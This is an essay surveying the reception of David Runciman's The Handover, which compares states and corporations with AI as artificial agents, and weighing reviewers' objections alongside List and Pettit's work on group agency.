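# Reception and Criticism of David Runciman's The Handover

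## What The Handover argues

*The Handover* is a 2023 book about political power and artificial intelligence. It argues that people have lived for several centuries with powerful artificial decision-makers, namely states and corporations, and that AI is best understood alongside them. The author, David Runciman, was Professor of Politics at Cambridge when the book came out and had earlier headed the university's politics department. He is now an honorary professor there and hosts the podcast *Past Present Future*, according to his agent's page, RCW Literary Agency's *David Runciman*. The British hardback came out on 7 September 2023, according to the publisher's page, Profile Books' *The Handover*. Liveright, a Norton imprint, published the American edition on 14 November, according to Kirkus Reviews' *The Handover*.

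Runciman (2023) opens *The Handover* by describing superhuman machines that people build for their own convenience. The machines make their builders richer and longer-lived, but nobody quite understands how they work, and they have nothing like a conscience. The description sounds like AI, and he spends a few pages on image generators, ChatGPT and GPT-4. He then says that people have built such machines before: states such as the United Kingdom and India, and corporations such as BP and Amazon. He spends much of the introduction trying to answer the obvious objection that states and corporations consist of people and are therefore just an extension of us.

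The first three chapters compare states and corporations with AI systems. Two historical chapters follow, one on tribes, churches and empires and one on the economic transformation of the last few centuries. The final three consider thinking machines in a world that states and corporations already run.

### Hobbes's automaton

The comparison starts from Thomas Hobbes, the English philosopher who published *Leviathan* in 1651, just after the English Civil War and the Thirty Years War. Leviathan is his name for the state, which he describes as an artificial man assembled out of its subjects. The picture at the front of the book shows a giant whose body is made of little people. Hobbes reasons that if life is only a motion of limbs that starts from some inner part, then a heart is only a spring and a watch has a kind of artificial life. Human skill can go further and imitate man himself by making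 a state, which is larger and stronger than any natural person and exists to protect natural persons. Runciman points out that the analogy also works in the other direction, since Hobbes's people move like machines.

Runciman considers how literally to take this, trying several readings and dropping most of them. A robot is a poor match because it has a body that one can touch, and the state has none. An algorithm is closer because it is a procedure for getting a result. A recipe cannot be eaten, but it produces food, and the state is likewise a procedure for producing safer and healthier people. Runciman then considers a proposal from the historian of science George Dyson, who read Leviathan as a diffuse artificial brain, an early relative of the neural network. Runciman likes the idea but rejects it because Hobbes never credits the state with any intelligence of its own. Hobbes thought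 groups were generally stupider than their members. He preferred monarchy, though he knew that royal families produce fools, because he thought it mattered more to have somebody in charge than somebody clever.

Runciman organises the book around the term *artificial agent*, meaning something made rather than born that can act in the world in its own right. He applies it to states, corporations and AI systems. He argues that the state's decisions are recognisably human, good and bad, and that its advantage over us is the scale of their consequences. He ties the term to Hobbes's phrase "artificial person" and to the older sense of "person" as a mask, through which an actor presents a character to an audience whether or not the mask can think.

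Runciman speaks more loosely in conversation than he writes in the book. In November 2023 he told the journalist Helen Lewis that the first line of *Leviathan* calls the state a robot (*Lewis-Runciman transcript*, 2023). In the book he tests "robot" as a reading of Hobbes's text and gives it up, though he still writes of the "robot-like qualities" of modern organisations.

Calling an organisation an agent raises the problem of *group agency*, the idea that an organised group can hold views and act on them in ways that can't be reduced to its members' views and acts. Runciman approaches it through a management-training exercise in which a team must cross an imaginary river full of sharks by stepping on pieces of paper. The team needs a collective body, because it has to become a kind of bridge, and a collective mind, because it has to agree on a plan. Outside the training room, groups often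 have one without the other. The slaves who hauled stone for the pyramids supplied a body but had no say in the plan, while a team of architects can share a plan and leave the dangerous work to others. Machines vary in the same way, since a thermostat acts without knowing anything and an algorithm can solve problems without a body.

Runciman does not insist that a state has a mind. It might have a will, or it might be only a "big, clunking fist". He is wary of going further because people who wanted to silence individuals have often appealed to what the group supposedly thinks. But he argues that nobody can explain the dominance of modern states and corporations without granting them some capacity beyond the thoughts and actions of their members. He also warns that if we overlook how they differ from us, we risk excusing them for the choices they make on our behalf.

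### Why modern organisations count as machine-like

States and corporations outlast the people in them. Hobbes's state is a mechanism that can break down but does not sicken or grow old, so it can carry out a decision long after the people who made it have died. Donohoe (2023), in *Paschal Donohoe reviews David Runciman's The Handover*, gives the example of a government social insurance scheme, whose effects on health can last a century. Some states and corporations thrive and others decay, but Runciman thinks all of them eventually die.

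Long life alone does not set modern states and corporations apart, because some pre-modern institutions have lasted longer. The Catholic Church is about two thousand years old, and Rome lasted longer than any state that exists today. Yet Runciman flatly denies that ancient Rome was a robot. For him, the most important difference is that modern states and corporations are *replicable*. There seems to be a blueprint that people can take from one country to another and make work in very different conditions. He argues that Denmark and South Korea have little in common apart from their prosperity, so the form of their institutions must contribute to it. Earlier societies found it very hard to transplant a model of collective life. He adds that the modern ease of copying is partly deceptive, and that no two states or companies are identical.

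Such a blueprint is useful only if the resulting institution works no matter who staffs it. This extends Hobbes's point about foolish kings to companies. Speaking to Lewis, Runciman praised the American state as an impersonal machine through which presidents come and go, and he called Donald Trump dangerous because Trump personalises it. His corporate example was OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, whose board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on the Friday before the interview. Altman returned within days. Runciman said that even if Altman were the cleverest man in the world, a majority on a board of six could still remove him. In Lewis and Runciman's account, the company's internal structure matters as much as the algorithm or the brains of the people who built it.

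### The two Singularities

Futurists use "the Singularity" for a moment when advances in machine technology change what it is to be human. Runciman argues that it would not be the first. His *First Singularity* is the change in human life brought about by modern states and corporations. Economic growth, nearly stagnant for millennia, exploded within two centuries. Life expectancy more than doubled, and education and leisure spread well beyond elites. He acknowledges that others credit the Industrial Revolution, capitalism or luck, and claims only that states and corporations "facilitated" the change. He also blames them for global wars, colonial exploitation and environmental damage.

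The *Second Singularity* is the comparable change that AI may bring. He writes about it in the conditional throughout the introduction.

Some reviews define the First Singularity differently from the book. Kirkus Reviews describes a first phase in which machines do our work and a second in which they do our thinking, while Donohoe takes the First Singularity to be the power that science gave people over nature. In the introduction, Runciman attributes it to states and corporations. His argument depends on this because states and corporations are still in place as the second transformation begins.

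Runciman calls states and corporations both the forerunners and the begetters of AI. The modern state dates from the seventeenth century and the modern corporation from the eighteenth and nineteenth, while AI began with twentieth-century computing, which state and corporate power made possible. He gave Lewis the example of the internet, which came out of the American military. He said a state that fears for its survival will spend heavily on projects that would get a company director fired, and that a few of those projects turn out to matter enormously.

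Runciman applies the same reasoning to *existential risk*, the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's prospects. He writes that if the world ends through war or the exhaustion of natural resources, states and corporations will have done it. Talking to Lewis, he extended this to killer robots and to biological terror or error. If one of these disasters happens, he expects the cause to be a loss of control over the political and economic machines that organise the world.

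Runciman then considers how the three kinds of artificial agent will deal with one another. States and corporations may fight over AI, and China, the United States, the European Union and India are already taking different paths. A worse possibility is that they will cooperate and leave people out. States and corporations have always been made up of people and needed them to function, but thinking machines could weaken that dependence. Runciman thinks we will have to decide what kind of artificiality we can live with. He does not think siding with the human against the artificial is the answer, because artificial agents have been shaping human life for hundreds of years and people alone would have little power over the outcome. He closes the introduction by asking which of these agents offers "the best chance of still being us".

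### General and narrow, answers and decisions

Computer scientists call an AI system *narrow* when it handles one kind of task, and *general* when it could do nearly anything a person can. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess in less than a day and that Runciman uses as an example of machine speed, is narrow. A state is something like a general AI, since it educates children, insures the sick, makes law and goes to war. A corporation is something like a narrow one. Its functions are very limited by comparison, as Donohoe notes, and it depends on a legal framework that states create.

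States also outrank corporations. Runciman told Lewis that even the most powerful companies lack an army and a currency, and that when Mark Zuckerberg announced a currency called Libra, the US Treasury stopped it. Hobbes was already worried about corporations inside the state, and Bryan Appleyard's review *Leviathan 2.0* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2023) quotes Hobbes's comparison of them to "worms in the entrails of a natural man". "General" here describes the range of things a state can act on, not its intelligence, since Hobbes's state is no smarter than the rest of us.

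Runciman also distinguishes between asking a machine for answers and letting it make decisions. An *answer* is information that someone remains free to ignore, while a *decision* settles what is done. If software reports that a scan looks cancerous, it has given the doctor an answer. If the hospital lets the same software schedule the operation, with nobody able to overrule it, the software has made a decision. Runciman finds machines that make decisions for themselves even more frightening than powerful machines that serve heartless people.

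Eagleton (2023), in *David Runciman's armchair politics*, reports the book's discussion of the invasion of Iraq. The British public correctly doubted that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction, which was the sort of factual question that large crowds can be good at answering. Deciding whether to go to war also meant weighing consequences that no such question could cover. In Eagleton's summary, the book later argues that a state that gives more political power to AI may get "better answers" but lose accountability and humanity, while one that widens public participation gains both but gets worse answers.

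Nuclear deterrence is the extreme case, because a machine that launches the weapons is making the decision rather than advising a human. Runciman told Lewis that mutually assured destruction is a game of chicken, which a player can win by showing that no human is left in the process to have qualms. He thinks this is one reason China is investing so heavily in AI weapons.

### Before ChatGPT

The book's opening pages make use of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, but Runciman (2017) had already presented the central comparison in *States, corporations, thinking machines*. He gave this talk to computer scientists at a symposium on kinds of intelligence at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Its subtitle, "artificial agency and artificial intelligence", separates acting from thinking. In the abstract, he mentions his interest in how robots differ from artificial corporations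 and markets, and in what happens to democracy when people franchise out decisions to machines.

On 22 January 2020 Runciman made the case again on *Exponential View*, Azeem Azhar's technology podcast. In the episode, *Superintelligence Already Rules the World*, Azhar (2020) introduces the argument in terms close to the book's, saying that we have lived with artificial decision-making machines for hundreds of years and call them corporations and states. The episode's title goes further than the book, because Runciman says in the first chapter that Hobbes's state has superhuman agency but not superintelligence. The talk and the podcast both came years before the reviews, so he was not replying to critics in either. His conversation with Lewis came after some of the reviews, but he did not answer any named reviewer in it.

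Smith's review, *Cyborgs Old & New*, and Appleyard's discuss what the long historical view adds to the debate about AI. Steve Donoghue's *The Handover by David Runciman*, in Open Letters Review, addresses whether things made up of people can be compared with AI at all, and Donohoe's review addresses whether states and corporations have any life apart from voters and shareholders. Eagleton's review concerns class and the meaning of "artificial"; Merion West's *The Handover* also criticizes the book for leaving terms undefined. The extract from Gideon Lewis-Kraus's *New Yorker* essay in Bear Pond Books' *The Handover* discusses the danger of an alliance between a democratic government and a fairly safe AI.

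## What admirers valued

Most of the book's admirers liked that Runciman sets AI in a history that starts long before computers, but they disagreed about whether that history is reassuring.

### Learning from older machines

Blake Smith, in *Cyborgs Old & New* (Literary Review, September 2023), values the long view as a defence against superstition. He describes a way of talking about AI that borrows from religion, in which a machine cleverer than people would make them believers again, forced to interpret and placate powers beyond their understanding. Smith finds Runciman's arguments against this outlook "salutary". If states and corporations are already vast, opaque and indifferent to individual feeling, then people have several centuries' experience of living under something inhuman, and a body of theory about it. Smith names Émile Durkheim, Max Weber and Michel Foucault, who in his account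 all saw modern life passing into impersonal forms, some with more horror than others.

In Smith's reading of Runciman, states and corporations will be the best means of restraining AI in the coming years, but they are also misusing it. The United States and China use it to watch their citizens, while companies such as Meta and Google supply states with data and manipulate their own customers. Smith concludes that anyone who wants to restrain AI faces a "double task", because they must also repair the institutions that would do the restraining. He suspects there may be only a generation to do it. He credits Runciman with seeing one obstacle, that voters who have lost faith in bureaucracies and markets turn to a charismatic populist or a technology boss in the hope of something more human, and he expects both to disappoint them.

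Smith goes further than Runciman by calling the state and the corporation "artificial intelligences" and saying that Hobbes saw the state this way. In his first chapter, Runciman denies that Hobbes gave the state any intelligence of its own. The double task remains despite this correction, because an institution can regulate or abuse a technology without being able to think.

Tim Adams, reviewing the book for the Guardian, found the idea of a second singularity persuasive. He took from it the lesson that societies need to extend to AI the checks they have built up on governments and companies.

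Runciman said something close to this in his November 2023 conversation with Helen Lewis, when an audience member who had to teach a course on whether AI is good or bad asked him a question. He replied that it is "always both", as the modern state has been, and that the outcome depends on how people design the institutions that control it. When someone else asked how to get the right structures, Lewis and Runciman turned to climate change. Runciman cited a rough estimate, which he would not vouch for, that 100 corporations are directly or indirectly responsible for 70 per cent of carbon emissions. He thinks it is very hard to change people's habits, but he said that rewiring 100 corporations is not hard in itself, only "very, very political". Lewis had already pointed to the treaties on nuclear weapons as a model for AI. These examples explain why Runciman looks to institutions first, but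 they don't show what a rewired AI company would look like.

The Publishers Weekly reviewer admired the book in August 2023 as a "searching meditation on creeping dehumanization" and praised Runciman's approach as "less technological than social and psychological". On this reading, people who worry that digital machines will replace them have missed the larger change, because collective systems have been absorbing individuals for centuries and AI will continue the process. The review in Kirkus Reviews (2023), which appeared online on 15 September, is cooler. Its reviewer valued the book as a "thoughtful, learned contribution" to a heated conversation, and concluded from it that AI is unlikely to master the world without guidance from governments and corporations.

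### No easy answers

Bryan Appleyard, who co-wrote *Novacene* with the scientist James Lovelock, admires Runciman for offering no easy answers and praises the "great honesty and clarity" with which he explains the question. Lovelock suggested that machines thinking 10,000 times faster than people might regard us much as we regard plants, and might even be fond of us, but Appleyard does not ask Runciman for a forecast of that sort. He compares the book with John Gray's *The New Leviathans*, another book about Hobbes published that autumn. Gray believes liberalism is collapsing, while Runciman "is not sure", and Appleyard does not hold this against him.

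Runciman's treatment of crowds is a good example of what Appleyard means. Hobbes thought groups were stupid, but the eighteenth-century philosopher Condorcet was more hopeful, suggesting that a well-run democracy might reach a collective intelligence the Leviathan never can. Runciman notes that a belief in the wisdom of crowds also underlies the modern faith in markets. Appleyard calls the idea that the market is an oracle "nonsense", and says that hardline free-market thinking can justify anything, especially the bad behaviour of companies. Elsewhere in the review he counts banks among the robots, and says they have brought the world to its knees "with appalling regularity", though each time people survived and tinkered with the machinery.

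Appleyard calls Runciman's passage about horses brilliant. The internal combustion engine ended horses' usefulness within a few decades, without anyone having to wish them harm, and Runciman suggests that people may go the same way. Appleyard adds that we might carry on alongside our horses, but perhaps only to go fox-hunting, which he considers daft, ugly and cruel.

He also finds the book "refreshingly free of ideology". Eagleton would disagree, since he reads it as a defence of a particular liberal tradition. The reviewer for Merion West would disagree too, having admired the book because it seemed to carry a definite political message in disguise. That reviewer calls Runciman a "liberal Straussian", after Leo Strauss, the political philosopher who argued that earlier thinkers hid their real teaching between the lines. On this reading, the book is secretly a plea for liberal democratic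 states to discipline the "sociopaths and psychopaths" who control the new technologies. Runciman's introduction only partly supports this, since he fears the heartless owners of machines less than he fears machines that decide for themselves.

### What the jacket quotations are worth

Publicity for the book also quotes three newspaper critics. Profile Books' *The Handover (Paperback)* quotes Jason Cowley of the Sunday Times, who called Runciman's erudition "formidable", and Sherelle Jacobs of the Telegraph, who called the book "quirky, meditational, disturbing". The American publicity, which Bear Pond Books reproduces, quotes John Thornhill of the Financial Times, who called it "ingenious" and "provocative". This report draws on the three reviews only through these jacket quotations, which are weak evidence because a publisher picks the warmest words and leaves out any reservations.

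Profile Books changed Smith's meaning considerably by cutting his words. It quotes him as saying that Runciman "makes salutary arguments [about] the most urgent problem we face". In the review, Smith says only that AI is the most urgent problem "in the minds of some". He mentions the salutary arguments four paragraphs later, and they are against treating AI as a kind of magic.

The American publicity also lists the New Statesman under "Praise for The Handover", for calling Runciman one of the most "luminously intelligent [writers] on politics". World of Books and RCW's *How Democracy Ends* both credit the line to John Gray, writing about Runciman's earlier book *How Democracy Ends*, and both give the original noun as "books". Gray's essay on that book, *How democracy dies*, came out in May 2018. The publicists' change to "writers" turned praise for the book into praise for its author. The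 New Statesman's review of *The Handover*, by Eagleton, was hostile. Profile also reuses old praise, including a Financial Times line by Mark Mazower about "a clear and forceful writer", which came from his review of *The Confidence Trap*, but it labels this as praise for Runciman in general.

### Reservations from friendly readers

Appleyard's one complaint is that the book "rambles slightly", and he half withdraws it by wondering whether there is any other way to cover "well, everything". Prospect (2023) listed *The Handover* among its books of the year for ideas and noted its range without complaint, saying that it considers what AI could mean for democratic citizens "among many other things".

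Paschal Donohoe had a more serious reservation. He reviewed the book for the Irish Times in October 2023, when he was Ireland's Minister for Public Expenditure and President of the Eurogroup, the group of euro area finance ministers. He enjoyed the book and thought few people were better equipped to write it, but he found the ideas "a little underdeveloped". He thought deliberative democracy, in which citizens weigh the arguments together before a decision, deserved "more than a few paragraphs". He also wanted more on how states, corporations and AI will deal with one another, and would have given up the chapters on the future of work or on the state's part in economic development to make room for it.

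The second request is hard to dismiss, because Runciman writes in the introduction that the relationships between AI and the older artificial agents "are the ones that will decide our fate". A much less friendly reader noticed the same gap. Ross Anderson, an editor at The Spectator World who reviewed the book for Air Mail in November 2023, granted that Runciman had a "reasonably compelling thesis", enough for a great article but not for a great book. Anderson picked out Runciman's explanation of why the American state paid for the research that led to the internet, which is that the state could see the value of machines talking to machines, "being a machine itself". Anderson's paraphrase is that machines like machines because they're machines. That is unkind, but the sentence he quotes does offer a resemblance instead of a reason. The explanation Runciman gave Lewis, that states spend recklessly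 when they fear for their survival, is better, and it doesn't depend on machines having an affinity for each other.

Donohoe's request about democracy is harder to judge. As a practising politician, he has an obvious interest in what voters and parliaments can still do. Runciman's remarks to Lewis's audience about designing institutions relate to the same subject but, going by Donohoe's account of the book, don't go much further into it than the book did. Donohoe ended by hoping for a sequel.

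### Is the book reassuring?

Adams thought the book tended towards optimism. But Runciman's hopeful conclusion depends on an "if", and Adams had his doubts about it.

The Kirkus reviewer took comfort from two passages. In one, Runciman asks whether the iPhone has done as much for human well-being as "the humble washing machine". In the other, he says that the state's ability to function comes from human beings. "We may have a chance, after all," the reviewer concludes. Neither passage is enough to support that conclusion. The first compares only benefits, and a technology with few benefits can still do a great deal of harm. On the second, Runciman raises the possibility in his introduction that thinking machines will weaken the state's need for people.

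Eagleton calls the account of the handover "oddly upbeat", referring to the past transfer of power to states and corporations. Runciman's introduction gives this description some support. He writes that people built these artificial agents to lead safer, healthier and happier lives, and adds, "And it has worked." But a few lines later he says that the same agents "have the power to kill us all", and that there is no guarantee they won't just because they haven't yet.

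The Merion West reviewer calls the thesis of The Handover "somewhat terrifying". Gideon Lewis-Kraus, in the New Yorker, takes Runciman's point to be that an alliance between a democratic government and a fairly safe AI "could derail civilization". This matches a passage near the end of the introduction, where Runciman asks what would happen if the state and the computer combined their power in ways that people could not control. He says this may already be happening and asks who would come to our rescue.

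Two of the trade reviewers quoted neighbouring sentences from the last paragraph of the introduction but reacted differently. Publishers Weekly's reviewer quoted the warning that "the merely human will be relatively powerless", while the Kirkus reviewer quoted the lines that follow, in which Runciman says the question is which artificial agents give us the best chance of remaining ourselves. In an endorsement printed with the American publicity, the historian Jill Lepore found in the book a "stirring call" for a renewed commitment to "all that is human". This is an odd reading, since Runciman says in the same paragraph of the introduction that it would be a mistake to fixate on the human.

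The book's central comparison can support both hope and fear. Anyone who thinks the first transformation turned out well can treat it as evidence that people can live with powerful artificial agents and limit them. But it is only one case, and on Runciman's account it isn't over, since the states and corporations that brought it about still have the means to destroy the world. Smith, the reviewer who acknowledges both sides, says that Runciman makes AI look less radically new than newspaper columnists suppose, "if not less terrifying".

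Runciman's introduction describes people as relatively powerless over what is coming, which is in tension with his statement, quoted by Appleyard, that "the fate of the species is in our hands". The two are consistent if "our hands" include the institutions that people build and can redesign, which is how Runciman put it to Lewis's audience. On that reading, how hopeful the book seems will depend a good deal on what a reader already thinks of governments and companies. Smith thinks that both "look unlikely to contain" AI as they stand, so he wants to repair them first.

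## Objections to treating states and corporations as machines

Smith can talk about repairing governments and companies because he accepts that they are machines of a kind. Several other reviewers disputed this part of Runciman's comparison with AI, and most of their objections would apply even if nobody had invented AI.

### Organisations consist of people

Steve Donoghue, in Open Letters Review, calls the comparison "intriguing, if obviously ill-fitting". He says Runciman overlooks its central flaw, which is that states and corporations consist of human beings and can't exist without them. AI, by contrast, increasingly exists independently of the people who create it and often works in ways they don't fully understand.

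Runciman raises the same objection in his introduction, conceding that states and corporations have never entirely escaped "their human origins and make-up". But he doubts that having people inside an organisation makes it any easier to understand. He told Lewis and her audience that we have all been in meetings that left us wondering how the outcome happened. He was talking about OpenAI's board, not Donoghue, but the remark weakens half of Donoghue's contrast, because opacity is not unique to AI.

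A meeting can baffle the people in it for reasons such as tiredness or a chairman with a plan, but also for a logical reason, which the philosopher Philip Pettit calls the discursive dilemma. *Individual Rationality Needn’t Generalize to Rational Consensus* gives a standard example, in which three judges decide by majority whether a defendant broke a contract. Under the law, he broke it if the contract forbade him to do something and he did it anyway. Suppose the judges think as follows.

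| | Did the contract forbid it? | Did he do it? | Did he break the contract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's views are consistent, but the majority's are not. Two of the three judges think the contract forbade the act, two think the defendant did it, and two think he didn't break the contract. If the court counts votes on the verdict, the defendant wins. If it counts votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion from them, he loses, although only Judge A thinks he should.

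Futility Closet's *The Discursive Dilemma* (2016) gives a starker case of Pettit's, in which three employees vote on whether to give up some pay. Each will agree only if the proposal meets several criteria. For each criterion, a majority thinks the proposal meets it, yet all three employees reject the proposal. This can happen with three criteria if each employee thinks a different one is unmet. If the group followed the majority view on each criterion, it would accept a sacrifice that none of its members supports.

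Pettit and the philosopher Christian List worked on the general problem and showed formally that a group can't, in general, stay consistent if it settles each question only by what its members think about that question. Its view on one matter may have to follow from its views on others, and in extreme cases no member will hold that view. Some philosophers doubt that this makes the group an agent in its own right. They point out that real committees often break the rules List and Pettit assume, for reasons that make sense for the individual members.

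The example supports Runciman's claim that a group's decisions can differ from what its members think, but it doesn't show that the group is independent of them. If Judge C decides that the contract did forbid the act, the contradiction disappears, and if all three judges resign, nobody is left to decide the case.

In his 2021 paper *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List accepts this difference but still defends the comparison. He says people *constitute* a group agent but typically only *cause* an AI system, by designing it and putting it into operation. He compares the makers of an AI system to parents, who do a great deal to shape their children but don't act through them once they have grown up. An AI system may need little or no human input once it is running, so it could become even more autonomous than a group. List first presented the paper at a Cambridge workshop in September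 2017, the same year as Runciman's talk at NIPS, and he credits earlier writers with noticing the parallel between groups and AI systems.

List, though, defines an agent by how it works, whatever it is made of. It must represent how things are, have goals, and be able to act on these representations and goals. Biological, electronic and social "hardware" can all support this. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) takes the same view, calling group agents and AI systems "two different examples of a similar phenomenon".

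List also explains why it matters whether an organisation is more than its members. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the company was sloppy at every level, but the law never held anyone responsible to a degree that seemed to match the deaths. List thinks we should hold the company itself responsible in such cases, as well as any individuals who carried out, authorised or designed what it did. Runciman similarly warns against letting states and corporations "off the hook".

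The difference Donoghue identifies is real, but it doesn't invalidate a comparison about agency. It matters much more to the question of how to stop the machine. The Merion West reviewer complains that Runciman discusses how organisations operate independently of individuals but ignores civil disobedience and protest. This is a fair complaint about the book's early chapters, because clerks can refuse orders and soldiers can desert, and a state that loses enough of them stops working.

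Runciman's first chapter describes the migrant workers who built the stadiums for the 2022 World Cup in Qatar, who had little chance of refusing. He says that they had no union and were poorly paid, and that their employers treated them more like construction materials than like partners. An organisation can depend completely on people without giving them any power over it, so the difference Donoghue points to is a safeguard only where the people inside are in a position to refuse.

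### What "artificial" means

Eagleton thinks the book's worst problems are conceptual. He says Runciman never properly defines "artificial" and uses it interchangeably with "collective" or "supra-individual". As Eagleton reads him, Runciman treats the isolated individual as real and the group as unreal, so any rational communal organisation counts as inhuman. On this view, attempts to make the state respond to people's needs, such as economic planning, would have to fail, because a state that became human would no longer be a state.

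The first charge is too strong, since Runciman's opening chapter explains what an artificial agent is. He also doesn't treat every collective as artificial. Eagleton himself quotes him saying that crowds "form and disperse naturally", like rainstorms or groups of animals. A crowd is as collective as a government department, so the difference must be that people set up the department to make decisions.

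Peter French, a philosopher of corporate responsibility, described such an arrangement more exactly. According to *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026), French argued that a corporation has an internal decision structure, made up of an organisational chart and a set of rules, which turns individuals' intentions and acts into a corporate decision. With a similar definition, Runciman would have avoided most of Eagleton's complaint.

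Eagleton is right, however, that the word "artificial" shifts in meaning. In his opening chapter, Runciman says that groups are like "other artificial versions of human beings", and the groups he has just discussed include mathematicians working on a problem and trainees crossing a conference-room carpet. Here "artificial" seems to cover any group with a common purpose.

The Merion West reviewer makes a similar complaint about "robot" and "state", joking that Runciman is so distracted by the jelly beans he uses to discuss the wisdom of crowds that he forgets to define his core concepts for about ninety pages. This is unfair about "robot", since Runciman explains why the word doesn't quite fit the state, though he still uses it loosely. Cambridge Literary Festival's *How We Gave Control of Our Lives to Corporations, States and AIs* (2023), the listing for his event with Lewis, omits this qualification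 and refers to "the robots that now rule our world".

The complaint about "state" is stronger. Runciman's opening pages give examples of states and several comparisons, but they do not make clear whether the courts or the voters are part of the state. This matters because if voters are part of the machine, an election is one of the machine's own operations, whereas if they are outside it, an election is one of the ways they control it. Runciman told Lewis that democracy is an algorithm, with inputs and outputs, which suggests that voters supply something to the machine but leaves unclear whether they are part of it.

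List's definition of an agent is tidier, but Runciman could not simply borrow it. List requires an agent to have something like beliefs and desires. He excludes a random collection of pedestrians. He also excludes workers on strike, because their joint action doesn't by itself create a new agent. He includes firms and states because social scientists can't explain their behaviour without treating them as pursuing goals. Economists model firms as maximising profit, and scholars of the Cold War modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as rational players in a game. List thinks this gives us a provisional reason to believe such agents are real.

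List also suggests that group agents are a special case of AI, an idea very close to Dyson's reading of Hobbes, which Runciman rejects. Both List and Runciman support the comparison between states and AI. List's account makes the likeness close but requires the state to have something like a mind, which Runciman's does not. However, if an agent needs less going on inside it, more things qualify as agents, and learning that states and AI systems are both agents tells us less.

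### Whose machine?

Donoghue, Eagleton and the Merion West reviewer each quote a version of Runciman's claim that the purpose of these machines is to make people "safer, healthier, happier".

Donoghue argues that power shapes states and profit shapes corporations, and that "no example of either ever came into being as a tool". This is too sweeping. OpenAI, as Lewis pointed out to Runciman, began as a non-profit research organisation whose board had no duty to maximise returns for shareholders, though it is not a reassuring exception, since it later added a profit-making division. But Donoghue is right about most cases. Hobbes's account of what a state is for gives a reason for having one but explains little about how any particular state arose, whereas Runciman's "We made them for our own convenience" sounds like a historical claim.

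Eagleton questions the "we" in the book's subtitle, *How We Gave Control of Our Lives to Corporations, States and AIs*. He asks whether it includes the millions of Indians who died as a result of British colonialism, the West Africans whom the French state and its companies subjugated, or the Native Americans whom European settlers massacred. He calls this history a "smash-and-grab" rather than a handover. In his account, the Leviathan was never independent of society. It served a specific class by opening up markets for investment and using coercion to secure cheap labour.

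Runciman's introduction lists colonial exploitation among the horrors that states and corporations can unleash "when they go wrong", and he told Lewis that the modern state had created the worst wars in history. But the list doesn't answer Eagleton's objection. A machine that has gone wrong has failed to do what it was meant to do. Eagleton thinks that colonial states were doing what they were meant to do, and that the people who ran them and profited from them would have agreed.

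The subtitle's "we" is also hard to reconcile with Runciman's reminder, in Smith's account, that humanity is "not a coherent political actor" and won't confront AI as a single side. If humanity can't act as one in response to AI, it is hard to see how it could have done so in the seventeenth century. List's division of responsibility would have helped here by separating the people who designed colonial institutions from those who authorised what the institutions did and those who carried it out. Most people who lived under those institutions did none of these things, and a "we" that includes everyone hides that difference.

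Eagleton also objects to Runciman's claim that modern states are replicable while earlier institutions were not. He says that feudalism spread across large parts of the globe, and that the British and Bolivian states are related by more than replication. Understanding either state, he argues, requires studying the colonialism, conflict and revolution that formed it. Donoghue calls Runciman's passage on Denmark and South Korea "startlingly stupid" without saying why, but Eagleton's argument supplies a reason. South Korea was a Japanese colony until 1945. Two countries may have similar institutions because the design works well anywhere, or because an army imposed it. Runciman can reply that he claims only that institutions became easier to transplant, and that he says no two states are identical. This reply defends his claim about replication but doesn't address who copied the institutions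 or who suffered for it.

I don't think Eagleton's class objection depends on showing that the state isn't a machine, and Runciman's comparison can hold even if the objection is correct.

A machine can be impersonal, in that it works whoever operates it, and still favour some people over others. A tax office that applies the same rules under every government may still favour landowners if they wrote those rules.

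Runciman himself gives evidence of this. He told Lewis that a great advantage of large political and corporate structures is that individuals can't capture them. In the same answer, he said that Silicon Valley makes much of its money from services that capture government agencies, and that the investor Peter Thiel had understood that the best monopoly is the state's. Runciman also warns in his introduction that the people who control thinking machines could use them to silence everyone else, and Eagleton raises the same issue of control about states and corporations.

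### Keeping the public out

Eagleton's most serious charge is political. He thinks *The Handover* really defends a liberal tradition in which people learn to accept "their alienation from the centres of power" for their own good. On his reading, Runciman admires politicians who see themselves as representing an impersonal state, and faults both socialism and fascism for treating the state as the "project" of a real group of people or a leader. Eagleton replies that liberal states had projects too and intervened in society as much as their rivals did.

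Eagleton's evidence is mostly what Runciman says about crowds, and some of it is weaker than it looks. Eagleton attributes to Runciman the view that crowds "run riot", but in the first chapter that phrase is part of a summary of what Hobbes believed. Other lines he quotes are harder to attribute to Hobbes, such as Runciman's statements that democracy must be "carefully managed" and that behind any wisdom of crowds there must still be the artificial agency of the state "to keep things in check".

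Eagleton then concludes from Runciman's discussion of Iraq that such decisions are, in Eagleton's words, "presumably" better left to the Leviathan. But one can believe that a crowd's good guess about Saddam Hussein's weapons doesn't settle whether to go to war, and still want voters or their representatives to decide. Eagleton adds in support that Runciman has written elsewhere that the war "may ultimately prove to have been justified", but this shows only what Runciman thought about the war.

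A better argument for Eagleton's reading is that Runciman's introduction focuses on protecting people from the machine. Runciman warns that a state or a computer could tell individuals to be quiet, and he draws lessons for AI from the long struggle to protect individuality from state power. The introduction offers much less on how people could direct the machine, which is what Eagleton wants them to be able to do.

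The disagreement is clearest in a sentence Eagleton quotes from later in the book: "We get to choose between an imperfect state or no state at all." Careful management looks sensible if those are the only options, but if there are others, the sentence excludes the most interesting question, which is what they are.

Runciman discussed this with the political theorist Lea Ypi on *Past Present Future* on 7 September 2023, the day the book came out in Britain. They talked about whether the modern state can be changed, whether it can be controlled, and whether it can be anything other than capitalist. Two months later, he told Lewis's audience that people can redesign institutions and rewire corporations, which suggests that his answer to the first two questions is yes. The third is harder for him. He told Lewis that powerful states combined with powerful corporations usually set off extraordinary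 growth, which is a reason to keep the combination but doesn't show that a modern state must have it.

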